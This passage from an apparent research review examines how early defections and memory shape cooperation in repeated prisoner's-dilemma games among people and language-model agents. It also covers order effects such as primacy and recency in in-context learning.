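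Early cooperation can also persist. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma, Qwen, GPT-OSS-120B and the two Llama models cooperated 99.9 to 100% of the time at every memory length from 1 upwards. Liu and colleagues call such combinations immune to the memory curse, but with almost no defections, these results don't show whether the models would forgive one. Two grim-trigger players would also cooperate 100% of the time if neither defected first. So would two copies of GPT-4, which never forgave a single opening defection, under the same condition.

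The Qwen pairs showed one small sign of real forgiveness. With 80 rounds in view, they earned an average of 199.90 points a round instead of 200. A measure that gives more weight to early rounds also fell slightly, so the lapse can't have come only at the very end. At least one pair must have defected briefly and then recovered. A forced defection in round 1 or round 100 would be a better test of forgiveness.

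### Where the good starts came from

Gemma had a perfect record at history lengths 1 to 80, and a single defection in any run would have changed its average payoff. Its agents therefore cooperated in all 48 of their opening moves across the three runs at each of these eight lengths. With a history length of 0, Gemma cooperated just 2.7% of the time, but an agent in round 1 has no past to see at any history length.

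The prompt is the most likely reason for the difference. Liu and colleagues used the same template in every round, including a sentence that tells the agent how many recent rounds it can see. At length 80, agents were told in round 1 that they could see 80 rounds, although none had been played yet. This may have led them to think about reciprocity from the start, while being told they could see 0 rounds may have made the game look like a single encounter. The software may also have filled the empty space for the record with something, but Liu and colleagues don't show what the agents saw there.

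The paper also doesn't report round 1 separately. The average at length 0 covers all 500 rounds, so Gemma's first few moves at that length could in principle have been cooperative too. Whatever the explanation, the agents' good starts were not a response to anything a partner had done. A different sentence in the prompt might have given the same models a bad start and a very different 500 rounds.

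Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, placed 100 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a two-dimensional space, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and could move towards or away from them. The software randomly assigned each agent to cooperate or defect in the first step. Over 500 steps, cooperation averaged 89.9% when agents remembered nothing, 26.0% when they remembered their last encounter with each neighbour, and 7.8% when they remembered the last three.

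Unlike Liu and colleagues' agents, Hishiki and colleagues' agents cooperated most when they had no memory. They could still see how their neighbours were currently behaving, so a neighbour's bad start stopped mattering as soon as it cooperated. The effect of memory also depended on the agents' randomly drawn personality scores. When the researchers left the scores out, cooperation fell less, from 96.2% with no memory to 50.9% with three remembered encounters. The researchers suggest that a few disagreeable or anxious agents spread distrust through the group.

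Hishiki and colleagues also used a program to score the emotional tone of the agents' sentences about the past, on a scale from −1 to +1. In the first 30 steps, the average score was +0.49 for agents without memory and −0.09 for agents that remembered three encounters. They conclude that the model is inherently inclined to read longer histories more negatively. But half the agents had begun by defecting, so those with longer memories also had more defections to write about. Giving every agent the same written history would separate the two explanations.

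### People who see only a few rounds

Liu and colleagues compare their results with those of *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a study that limited what people could remember. In groups of eight, 368 students played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs had the same proportions as Liu and colleagues'. Players switched anonymous partners each round, and each pair met about 20 times. Depending on the group, the screen showed between zero and four of the pair's most recent encounters.

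Cooperation was highest, at about 60%, among people who saw two encounters, and fell to about 10% among those who saw none. With four visible encounters, it was significantly lower than with two but ended above 50%. This decline is much gentler than GPT-OSS-20B's, but it does not show how people would behave if they could see 80 rounds.

Ma and colleagues found that a longer record had two opposing effects. People who had seen only cooperation became less likely to defect as the record grew, but a partner's past defections counted for more than past cooperation. They summarised both effects in a formula. If the partner cooperated in n of the last L encounters, a person who responds to the partner's record cooperates with probability

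(n/L)^(0.097L) × (1 − 0.30^L).

If the partner has always cooperated, the formula gives 0.91 with two visible encounters and 0.99 with four. If the partner defected half the time, it gives 0.80 and 0.76, respectively. The formula has no order effect because it counts the partner's cooperative moves regardless of when they came. It also reproduces the peak at two encounters, but this is weak support for the formula because Ma and colleagues chose its two constants to match the average cooperation rates.

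These students showed lock-in too. Whatever their recent history, pairs drifted towards constant cooperation or constant defection and then rarely left. When the record showed only defection, people who saw one encounter were more likely to try cooperating again than people who saw two or more. Most of Lount and colleagues' students had recovered from two early defections, but their scripted partner kept cooperating until they did. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, someone had to risk cooperating first. Neither the groups nor the screens varied how a pair began, so we don't know how often the first encounter decided whether the pair ended up cooperating or defecting.

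### Tables, stories and totals

An agent's reaction to its history might depend on how the prompt presents it. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between copies of the same model. They gave the history as a table or in sentences, and with or without a summary of totals such as each player's cooperation rate. For each model, the largest difference between any two of the four formats was:

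| Model | Format of the history (percentage points of cooperation) | Format of the agent's persona (percentage points of cooperation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0 | 7.7 |

The history's format made a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2, whose agents cooperated less when they read the history in sentences than in a table. The persona's format mattered far more. The persona was a short description of the agent as a strategic player out to maximise its payoff, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when it was written as a paragraph and 23.0% when it was a list of bullet points.

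Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had already concluded from similar games that the format of the history has only small effects. This makes it safer to compare experiments that present the record differently. But in the history test, GPT-5.2's agents all had the paragraph persona and almost always cooperated, so their records contained hardly any defection for a format to make more or less prominent.

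Ye and colleagues also tested the history formats against four opponents with fixed strategies, including one that always defected and one that chose at random. Averaged over these opponents, adding totals to a history written in sentences changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by 11.4 points, about four times the largest difference between formats when copies of the model played each other. The largest average difference for any other model was 5.2 points. Format may therefore matter more when the opponent defects, at least for some models.

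The totals are useful for studying first encounters because they don't show order, so an agent that relies on them has no reason to treat a defection in round 1 differently from one in round 6. However, all four formats listed the rounds from first to last, while Hishiki and colleagues put the latest encounter at the top. Neither team reversed its list, so within each experiment the earliest event always appeared at the same end of the list.

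## From the first partner to the next, in people and in language-model agents

A bad experience with a first partner may change how people and agents treat the next one. Chen's agents did something similar when they rechecked teammates who had never failed.

Some carry-over is sensible, because the first partner's behavior is evidence about the population that the second comes from. An agent that knows nothing about strangers and starts from the uniform prior used earlier will put the probability that the next stranger cooperates at 2/3 if its first partner cooperated and 1/3 if that partner defected. After 25 partners, whether any one of them cooperated, including the first, changes the estimate by only 1/27, or about 4 percentage points.

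Adults have dealt with many strangers before they enter a laboratory. Someone whose experience amounts to 20 earlier partners, 14 of them cooperative, should lower their estimate of the chance that a new partner will cooperate only from 0.68 to 0.65 after one defection. A strong reaction to a single partner is reasonable only if the person thinks the laboratory game is unlike anything they have encountered before.

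### Many games, each with a new partner

Economists study this by having each subject play a series of repeated games. Each game is of uncertain length and played with an anonymous partner, and the software randomly assigns a partner for the next one. Gill and Rosokha (2020), in *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had 394 students play 25 such games. After every round there was a 75% chance of another, so games lasted four rounds on average. With about 15 people in a session, each student played each of the others about twice without knowing it.

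The experimenters in this design observe how the first partner behaves but don't control it. However, subjects are matched with partners at random, and both players choose their opening moves before seeing the other's, so a subject's own behaviour in a game can't explain how the partner opened it. The link between one partner's opening and the subject's opening with the next partner is therefore much better evidence of influence than the link between a pair's first round and its later rounds. It is still imperfect evidence, because a whole session can drift towards defection, and subjects in that session will then meet more defectors and also defect more.

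Dal Bó and Fréchette found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that subjects were more likely to cooperate in the first round if their previous partner had done so. Gill and Rosokha replicated the earlier findings on how experience affects first-round choices. This link doesn't show how long the first partner's influence lasts. If people reacted only to their most recent partner, the first partner would affect game 2 but not game 3. If they kept a running estimate with a learning rate of 0.2, the first partner's weight would fall to about 11% of its original value after ten more partners.

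Incentives also limit a first partner's influence. When cooperation could not be an equilibrium, because defecting paid more even against a partner who would punish it, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience. A good first partner could at most delay this. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a later survey of many such experiments, confirms that cooperation is more likely to arise when it can be an equilibrium. Early partners can matter more in these games, because both cooperation and defection can sustain themselves.

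### Different lessons from the same partners

In Gill and Rosokha's experiment, subjects chose one of ten complete strategies at the start of each game, and the software played it for them. If a partner defected, the software retaliated only if the chosen strategy included retaliation, and subjects could change their strategy only for the next partner. This separates what subjects learned about partners in general from retaliation against a particular one.

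Subjects also earned money for accurately guessing how often other participants chose each strategy. They guessed in the first game, before any contact with the others, and again in the last. The first guess predicted how much they cooperated throughout the 25 games. Their beliefs became more accurate with experience, and the final beliefs predicted cooperation at the end. So people already differ in what they expect of others before they meet their first partner, and those differences may account for some of what looks like the effect of a bad start.

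Subjects' trust, as measured by a survey, had no detectable link to their beliefs or behaviour in the first game. But over the whole series, trusting subjects cooperated more, and by the end they were more optimistic about others. They reacted more strongly to cooperative partners, while less trusting subjects reacted more strongly to uncooperative ones.

A simple learning rule shows how far apart this can drive two people. Suppose that after a good partner, a person's estimate of how many strangers cooperate moves a fraction *a* of the way towards 1, and after a bad partner it moves a fraction *b* of the way towards 0. If half of all partners cooperate, the estimate ends up fluctuating around

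a/(a + b).

That is 0.67 when *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, and 0.33 when the two values are swapped. Two people with these settings could meet the same partners in the same order and still disagree permanently. The first partner's influence fades in both, so a lasting gap between two people who had the same bad start is not evidence that the start caused it.

### Defections that people expect

In games with a known last round, nearly everyone eventually meets a partner who defects. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) re-analysed five earlier experiments in which 340 subjects played a series of such games with changing partners. First-round cooperation was close to zero in two-round games. In four-round games, it was low and fell slightly with experience. In games of eight or ten rounds, it rose from one game to the next.

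Yet in most of these treatments, hardly anyone still cooperated in the last round. People in the longer games repeatedly saw a partner defect at the end, and then opened more cooperatively with the next stranger. Embrey and colleagues found that subjects learned to cooperate until some late round and then defect, and that this round moved earlier with experience. A defection in round 10 can thus change how a person ends the next game without making them less cooperative at its start. An opening defection can't be explained by the game being about to end, which may be why it does more harm.

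People's first-round choices also depended on how attractive cooperation was. Embrey and colleagues compared games of two lengths, adjusting the payoffs so that cooperation was equally attractive in both. First-round cooperation rates in the two games stayed similar throughout the experiment.

Habits can also carry over when the rules change. In a laboratory experiment with 168 people, some played six games in which each round was followed by another with probability 7/8, and then 21 games in which the probability was 1/8. Others played the two sets in reverse order. Cooperating could be in a player's interest in the long games but not in the short ones. People who had played the long games first cooperated fairly often at the start of the short ones and then quickly stopped. But people who played the short games first did the same, perhaps because daily life had already given them a habit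 of cooperating.

In the other direction, early defection did little apparent harm. After 21 short games with a good deal of defection, people cooperated at a comparatively high level from the first round of the long games. The experimenters chose which set came first, so this experiment did manipulate early experience. But the incentives changed along with the partners, and people read new instructions before the second set. The results therefore show that people can still cooperate under better rules after a run of uncooperative partners, but they don't show what happens when the rules stay the same.

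### The hot-stove effect

All these subjects had to play with the partners the software assigned. Outside the laboratory, someone who has had a bad experience with a stranger can avoid strangers altogether, and then never finds out whether the first one was typical. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

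Suppose that 70% of strangers cooperate. Dealing with a stranger earns 3 points if the stranger cooperates and nothing if the stranger defects, while working alone always earns 1.5. Dealing with strangers is the better choice, since it earns 2.1 points on average. But a person who keeps dealing with strangers only while they have averaged at least 1.5 points so far will switch to working alone as soon as they have met more defectors than cooperators.

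If the first partner defects, the person gives up on strangers immediately and never meets another. If the first partner cooperates, the chance of giving up later is only (0.3/0.7)², or about 18%. Altogether, 43 out of 100 people eventually give up on strangers, 30 of them because their first partner defected.

Everyone in this example judges the evidence correctly. With an estimate of 1/3 after one defection, the next deal has an expected value of 1 point, so working alone looks better. The mistake is to ignore what another attempt could reveal, which matters if there are many more partners to come. People who are too optimistic correct their error because they keep meeting strangers and seeing how they behave. If those who gave up could watch strangers deal with others, their pessimism would disappear too.

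A weaker version can occur even when nobody can refuse a partner. Take the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and, again, a 75% chance of another round. A subject who plays tit-for-tat meets a first partner who always defects, and earns an expected 3 points. With the second partner, who plays tit-for-tat, the subject always defects and earns an expected 8. Tit-for-tat would have earned 12 with the second partner, but the subject has only seen it earn 3, so defection looks far better. The subject won't discover otherwise without trying to cooperate again. Even if half of all partners always defect and the other half play tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat averages 7.5 points a game and constant defection averages 6.

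Gill and Rosokha's subjects had some protection against this trap because they tested pairs of strategies against each other before the first game. This let them see what two cooperative strategies earn together, so they had less need to learn it from a partner.

### Language-model agents with a new partner every round

Five recent experiments with language-model agents are relevant to the question, but none sets the behaviour of an agent's first partner and then measures how the agent treats the next one. Four vary something else and only observe first encounters. The fifth changes the order of past prices rather than the order of encounters.

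*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared games with a fixed partner to games with a new partner in every round. It used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without written reasoning. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. When partners changed, the prompt showed the new partner's moves in its last three rounds. In one version, it also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

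In their prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative move costs the player 1 point and gives the other player 2, and mutual defection earns 1 point each. The average payoff is therefore 1 plus the share of cooperative moves, which makes it possible to read cooperation off the payoffs:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Average payoff | Implied cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 1.10 | 10% |
| Same partner every round | 1.77 | 77% |
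| New partner every round, with its record | 1.41 | 41% |
| New partner every round, with its record and those of its past partners | 1.36 | 36% |

Many agents' first partner defected. When partners changed every round, all the models except the two Gemini versions defected in 50 to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of these two games even when their partners stayed the same.

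In later rounds, agents defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in their last round, which is ordinary punishment. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, even though a good record should be reassuring.

A bad first partner could explain this. Only agents in the first round have no record, so the comparison also sets agents with no experience against agents that have already met someone. If an agent's first partner defected, the agent may distrust the next partner despite that partner's good record. But the agent now has a record too, and if it defected in round 1, it may expect its next partner to punish it, which makes defecting a reasonable reply. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could write the first round into the prompt, keep the agent's own move cooperative, vary only what the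 first partner did, and then introduce a stranger with a fixed record.

Punishment based on the last round can also pass a defection from one pair to another. Suppose every agent defects against a partner who defected in its last round and otherwise cooperates. A, who has just defected, meets B, who has just cooperated. B punishes A, while A cooperates with B. B's last move is now a defection, so its next partner will punish B. A single opening defection can travel through the population forever, much as it alternates between two tit-for-tat players. Agents with information about past partners cooperated slightly less, although that information should have helped by showing when a defection was only a punishment, as B's was.

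Tewolde and colleagues also report that, with changing partners, agents cooperated more when the chance of another round was lower. In the version without information on past partners, the payoffs imply that agents cooperated 54% of the time when the chance of another round was 70%, 41% when it was 80%, and 32% when it was 90%. They call this counterintuitive, since agents have less reason to cooperate when they expect fewer future rounds. But first rounds make up about 30% of all rounds when the chance is 70%, and about 10% when it is 90%. If agents cooperate most in the first round, before anyone has a record, shorter games will show a higher average even if the chance of another round doesn't affect how agents act in any given round.

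### What totals and plans preserve of the first partner

How much a first partner can affect an agent's later cooperation depends on what the agent's later prompts include. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had every pair among five copies of a small open model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in each episode. The prompt included the record of the current match and the total numbers of cooperative and defecting moves from earlier episodes, but it never identified the partner.

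In the first episode, when an agent meets its second partner, its prompt contains nothing about the first. From the second episode on, the first partner's ten moves make up at most a quarter of the total, which doesn't show that they came first. This makes the set-up poorly suited to looking for a first partner's special influence, though it is a good model of how to prevent it.

Jung and colleagues varied how many agents were instructed to stay cooperative and resist retaliating. On average across the three reasoning models, when two of the five agents had this instruction, the other three cooperated more than in a group without such agents. On average across Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which don't reason at length before answering, they cooperated less. The cooperative agents were present in every episode, so the result can't show whether meeting them early made more difference than meeting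 them late.

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), early experience had more opportunity to affect later play. Six copies of the same model played matches against each other. In the first round of each match, the prompt described the opponent as unknown. But in a planning step every five rounds, the agent could read about all its past matches, and the resulting plan was in the prompt when it chose its moves. A remark about untrustworthy opponents after the first match could have influenced the agent's opening moves in many later matches.

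The experiment compared three tournaments. In one, each agent tried to maximise its own score. In another, two teams of three competed and agents met only members of the other team. The third combined both goals, and agents met everyone. The table shows how often agents opened a match by cooperating, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Individual goal | Opposing team only | Both goals, everyone meets |
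|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.27 (0.20–0.34) | 0.26 (0.16–0.35) | 0.39 (0.31–0.47) |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 0.29 (0.22–0.37) | 0.29 (0.19–0.38) | 0.43 (0.35–0.51) |
| Cogito 14B | 0.61 (0.53–0.69) | 0.71 (0.62–0.81) | 0.65 (0.58–0.73) |

Two of the three models cooperated more with unknown opponents in the combined tournament. Tonini and Galke see this as support for a theory that repeated contact and group rivalry together promote cooperation, even in first encounters. A simpler explanation is that two of an agent's five opponents in this tournament are teammates, so an unknown opponent is a teammate 40% of the time. In the other two tournaments, an unknown opponent is never a teammate. An agent could therefore open more cooperatively in the combined tournament without having learned anything from earlier matches.

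The intervals are also somewhat too narrow. They are about as wide as they would be if every opening were independent, but openings in the same tournament can follow the same plan, and each tournament ran only five times per model.

One could look for carry-over directly in the records from these tournaments by comparing how agents opened their second match, depending on whether their first opponent had opened with defection. But each tournament has only 30 agents per model. If half of them had a first opponent that opened with defection, even a difference of 35 percentage points could be due to chance.

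### First contact in agent societies

In these games, the organisers decide who meets whom. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let agents choose whom to interact with. Fifty agents with different personas and lasting memories could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats, and they had no task to complete. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, using a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters.

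Almost all agents talked to many others in the first hours, and then most pairs fell silent. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair as lasting if it stayed in contact for at least seven consecutive hours. Each hour, a pair that was talking had on average a 4.2% chance of becoming lasting. A pair that had fallen silent had a 1.4% chance per hour of resuming contact, which means an average wait of about 71 hours, longer than the 56 hours analyzed. A hot-stove effect could arise here, since agents that stop talking get no new evidence about each other. But pairs may also stop for reasons unrelated to a bad impression, such as having nothing left to say.

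The researchers then measured the emotions and traits that agents expressed during each pair's first two hours of contact, using simple detectors trained on the model's internal activity. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions were 1.24 times as likely as average to become lasting, and the figure for traits was 1.30. For the worst-matched pairs, the figures were 0.69 for emotions and 0.59 for traits. The chance of becoming lasting ranged from about 2.5% to 5.5%, so even the best-matched pairs rarely lasted. Similarity between the agents' personalities made almost no difference.

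This evidence about first encounters is observational, because nobody assigned pairs a good or bad first conversation. Agents who get along may express similar emotions for the same reason they later stay in touch. The measure also predicted lasting contact no better than counting how much the pair talked in those first hours.

The result also did not hold for every model. In ten worlds run with Llama 4 Scout, well-matched pairs had 1.04 times the average chance when judged by emotions and 1.01 times when judged by traits, which is no effect. One of those worlds gave 1.39 for emotions, higher than the average for the Qwen worlds, so running only that world would have suggested a strong first-contact effect.

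In another part of the study, Alisch and colleagues did manipulate memory, by giving agents the accumulated memories of an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. The recipients' answers on personality tests moved about 60% of the way towards that agent's. These memories covered a whole history rather than a single meeting, but an experimenter could use the same method to give two copies of an agent memories that differ only in how their first conversation went, and then watch how each approaches a stranger.

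### The same prices in a different order

Only one experiment in this group changes the order of past events, and its agents have no individual partners. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 50 agents based on GPT-5 decide whether to join an activity that became more valuable as more agents joined. At each of six prices, every agent predicted how many would take part. The researchers compared the predictions with the number that economic theory implies, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see.

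Some agents saw prices that swung widely at first and then settled near the middle, and others saw the same list in reverse. Two more groups saw prices that steadily rose or fell. The table shows the typical error, measured in number of participants, when the benefit from other participants was strong.

| Order of the prices | One past round visible | Longest history |
|---|---|---|
| Wide swings first | 18.7 | 13.9 |
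| Wide swings last | 18.7 | 9.1 |
| Steadily rising | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Steadily falling | 17.2 | 5.0 |

With the longest history, agents that began with wide swings did clearly worse than those that ended with them. The gap was absent when agents could see only one past round, so something in the longer record seems to have produced it, which would fit a lasting effect of a confusing start. With the steady sequences, however, a longer history made the order matter less. Reversing them made a difference of six participants with a short history and almost none with a long one.

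Neither comparison isolates an order effect. The errors are averages over all six rounds, including early rounds in which the groups had seen different prices. The agents' decisions also determined the attendance figures they later read, so the two records differed in more than order. Giving the groups the same attendance figures in opposite orders, then a seventh round at the same price, would show whether the opening prices still mattered once all the agents had the same evidence.

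## The same examples in a different order: primacy and recency in in-context learning

That experiment lacked a control that presents the same evidence in a different order. Such controls are routine in research on in-context learning. A researcher puts a few labelled examples in a prompt, such as snippets of film reviews marked positive or negative, adds an unlabelled one and records the model's answer. The researcher then shuffles the labelled examples and asks again. In most of these tasks the order carries no information, so a changed answer is an order effect.

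However, an order effect could reflect recency rather than primacy. A model that always repeated the last label it saw would also change its answers when someone shuffled the examples. Most of this research shows that order matters, but much less of it shows whether earlier or later examples have more influence.

### Early findings and the present state

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, put four labelled film-review snippets in all 24 possible orders. With some orders, GPT-2 and GPT-3 models classified over 85% of new snippets correctly, and with others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Bad orders mostly made a model give nearly every snippet the same label.

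No order worked well for every model. One order gave a large GPT-2 model 88.7% accuracy but gave the next smaller version only 51.6%. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders separately for two sizes of GPT-3, and the rankings had a correlation of just 0.05. If the models had all been biased toward the earliest examples, or all toward the latest, the rankings should have been much more similar.

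Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found an equally wide range of accuracy, from 54.3% to 93.4%, in a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters. The model also showed recency, with no sign of an extra advantage for the first example. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new snippets negative. In a task about facts, it gave the answers from the third and fourth examples 14 and 16 percentage points too often, and those from the first and second about 8 points too often each.

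The best-known evidence for primacy comes from a different kind of test, in *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Models received a question and 10 to 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and the test varied that passage's position. Models did best when it came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20% when the passage was in the middle, and in the worst cases it was lower than the 56.1% the model scored with no passages.

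This pattern is not universal either. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long inputs, placed facts at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with facts near the end. Some Llama models still favoured the start, but in long inputs a fact in the middle was often easier to find than one at the start. These tests also measure whether a model can find a fact. A game record of 80 short lines is easy to search, and the harder problem is deciding how much weight to give each line.

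Shuffling the examples has a smaller effect in newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-5 Nano, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Reordering the same examples produced an average standard deviation in accuracy of 1.97 percentage points, compared with 2.25 for switching to different examples. A standard deviation of 1.97 points implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders, whereas the gap for GPT-3 was 39 points.

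The best orders were still specific to the task. Li and colleagues could find a good order by trying up to 128 of them on a separate set of questions, but the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another. They call GPT-5 Nano the most sensitive to order, though its standard deviation of 2.34 points is lower than that of three of the open models. It stands out only because order affected its results more than the choice of examples did.

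### Why position matters to a model that reads left to right

Language models of this kind are almost all transformers. For each token, a transformer computes attention weights and uses them to mix in information from other tokens. A causal mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. If example A comes before example B, only what the model stores at B can reflect both examples. Swapping the examples therefore changes what the model stores. Most models also encode each token's position directly.

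The causal mask allows either early or late tokens to have more influence on the answer, depending on how the model was trained. Early tokens can affect the answer through every token that follows them. Late tokens are closest to the answer, and in ordinary text the nearest words are usually the best guide to the next one.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, produced both biases by training models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. In one task, the models had to repeat the whole list in any order. Two GPT-2 models and a small Llama model did this almost perfectly but tended to begin at the start of the list, even though the correct answers in training were in random order. In the other task, they had to repeat only the last one to seven nouns. The last noun was in every answer and the seventh from the end was in only one in seven, so the models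 learned to favour the end. After training on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models remembered the two ends better than the middle, while the Llama model still remembered nearly everything.

Salvatore and colleagues also trained two other architectures to repeat the whole list. A recurrent network, which reads left to right without attention, also started from the beginning. T5, whose encoder lets every word attend to every other word, was about equally likely to start anywhere. T5 differs from the other models in other ways as well, but the comparison suggests that reading in one direction contributes to primacy.

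In the GPT-2 and Llama models, they linked primacy to attention sinks, which are initial tokens that receive a large share of attention but carry little meaning. Disrupting the layers with the strongest sinks damaged recall across the list, most for the first noun and hardly at all for the last few. But they disrupted entire layers, so the loss may not be due to the sinks alone.

Reciting a list from the top is also a weak form of primacy, because a model could recite a partner's moves in order from round 1 and still weight them all equally when choosing its own.

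Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each of ten words contributed to the prediction of the next word at every layer of four models. The last two words accounted for 30 to 40% of the total in the early layers, compared with 20% under equal weighting, and their share grew steadily with depth. In some models, the first two words had a small advantage in the early layers, but it faded in later ones.

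Part of this apparent recency effect is unavoidable, because a transformer computes its prediction from the last position alone. Anything that affects the prediction, including information from the first word, has to reach that position by the final layer. The early layers are more informative, and recency was stronger than primacy there too.

### Heads that favour late examples and heads that cancel them

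Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with three to four billion parameters label a sentence when given up to twelve labelled examples. In the middle layers, attention heads, which are units that each compute attention separately, store the class of each example's sentence at its label. About ninety "reader" heads in later layers then attend to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence's and copy them.

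The reader heads give the last example 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of an equally relevant first one. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first example to the last (a nat is a unit of log-odds, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). In the Qwen model, 24 other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the probability of the most recent label. Without these heads, the model favoured whichever label came last.

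With the brakes in place and twelve examples, shuffling the examples did not change the average margin in favour of the right label. This alone is weak evidence, because if the examples were already in random order, another shuffle would leave the average unchanged in any model, however biased. The bias does appear once the brakes are removed, which is better evidence that they counteract it. With only six examples, the brakes push the model away from the latest label, so even the direction of an order effect can depend on the length of the record.

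Shuffling still moved the margin by more than one nat in half of the individual prompts. The average margin was 0.68 nats, which gives the right label a probability of 66% when there are two to choose from. Subtracting one nat lowers that to 42%, enough to reverse the answer. The model is therefore neutral to order on average but often unstable on a single prompt, as Lu et al. and Li et al. also found from outside the model.

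Gao and Gao don't know why training produces the brakes. They expected extra training on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, and it didn't. They found the same kinds of heads in Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the base model's circuit also worked in a version trained to follow instructions. But they studied only how models label short sentences, not decisions made after written reasoning.

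### Is primacy a mathematical necessity?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that primacy is unavoidable in models with a causal mask. Their proof assumes that attention weights are never negative and at least one token attends to an earlier one; that no token attends to a later one; and that the output depends on both the content and the position of the tokens.

They define a position's privilege as the total attention it receives from itself and all later positions. If each of ten tokens spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, the first would receive

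1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.93

in each layer, and the last would receive 0.1. Wu and colleagues state that under the first two premises privilege always falls from one position to the next.

That is true of evenly spread attention but not in general. Suppose there are three tokens and one layer. The first token can attend only to itself. The second gives 10% of its attention to the first and 90% to itself, and the third gives 10% to the first, 80% to the second and 10% to itself. The tokens receive totals of 1.2, 1.7 and 0.1, so the second has more privilege than the first even though the premises hold. The first token can't have less privilege than the last, but only because the first gives all its attention to itself and the last receives attention only from itself.

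Even this wouldn't imply primacy as psychologists use the word. Wu and colleagues define primacy bias as any change in the output caused by reversing the input, so a model that always repeated the last label would meet the definition. They prove only that reversing some input changes the output, which follows from the third premise, that position matters. The mask alone doesn't guarantee such a change. In a transformer with one attention layer and no encoding of position, the last token receives a weighted sum of what came before, and the sum is the same in any order.

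High attention to a token is also doubtful evidence that the token influences the answer. In Gao and Gao's Qwen model, the most selective readers put about 35% of their attention on the first token of the prompt. When Gao and Gao removed what that token contributes in those layers, answers to prompts with repeated labels didn't measurably change. The first token seems to receive attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

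Wu and colleagues report experiments in which early information had more influence, but they used numerical anchors, not a series of equally relevant examples. The theorem supports at most the claim that order matters, and the models that Zhao and colleagues and Gao and Gao studied show that the effect can be recency.

Their result on how much computation it takes to remove the bias is more useful. A researcher can cancel order effects by averaging a model's answers over every order of the examples, but ten examples have 3,628,800 orders. Game records have far fewer distinct orders because most of their moves are identical. In the 32-round record described earlier, the partner's two defections can fall in only 496 pairs of rounds. An experimenter could run all 496 and see how the agent's next move depends on when the defections came.

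### Two tests that do show a direction

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) found consistent primacy in Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google. In each prompt, Fitch gave the model two documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. Fitch swapped both the order of the documents and the words they recommended, to separate a preference for the first document from a general preference for one word.

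Gemma favoured the first document by 0.172 to 0.884 nats in all ten versions of the test, which presented the same disagreement in different wording. If the model were otherwise indifferent, it would choose the first document's word with a probability of 54% in the weakest case and 71% in the strongest. Primacy tended to be stronger when the two documents used identical sentences, though Fitch notes that the design doesn't fully isolate this effect. Game records are also highly repetitive, because every line has the same form.

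How the prompt described the documents mattered more than their order. In one version, presenting them as an official guideline and a recent team update shifted the choice by 1.054 nats, about four times as much as position did. If this carries over to games, telling an agent that its partner sometimes makes mistakes may matter more than where a defection appears in the record, as it did for GPT-4. But Fitch tested only one model on 13 pairs of words, and with two documents the test could not compare the start with the middle.

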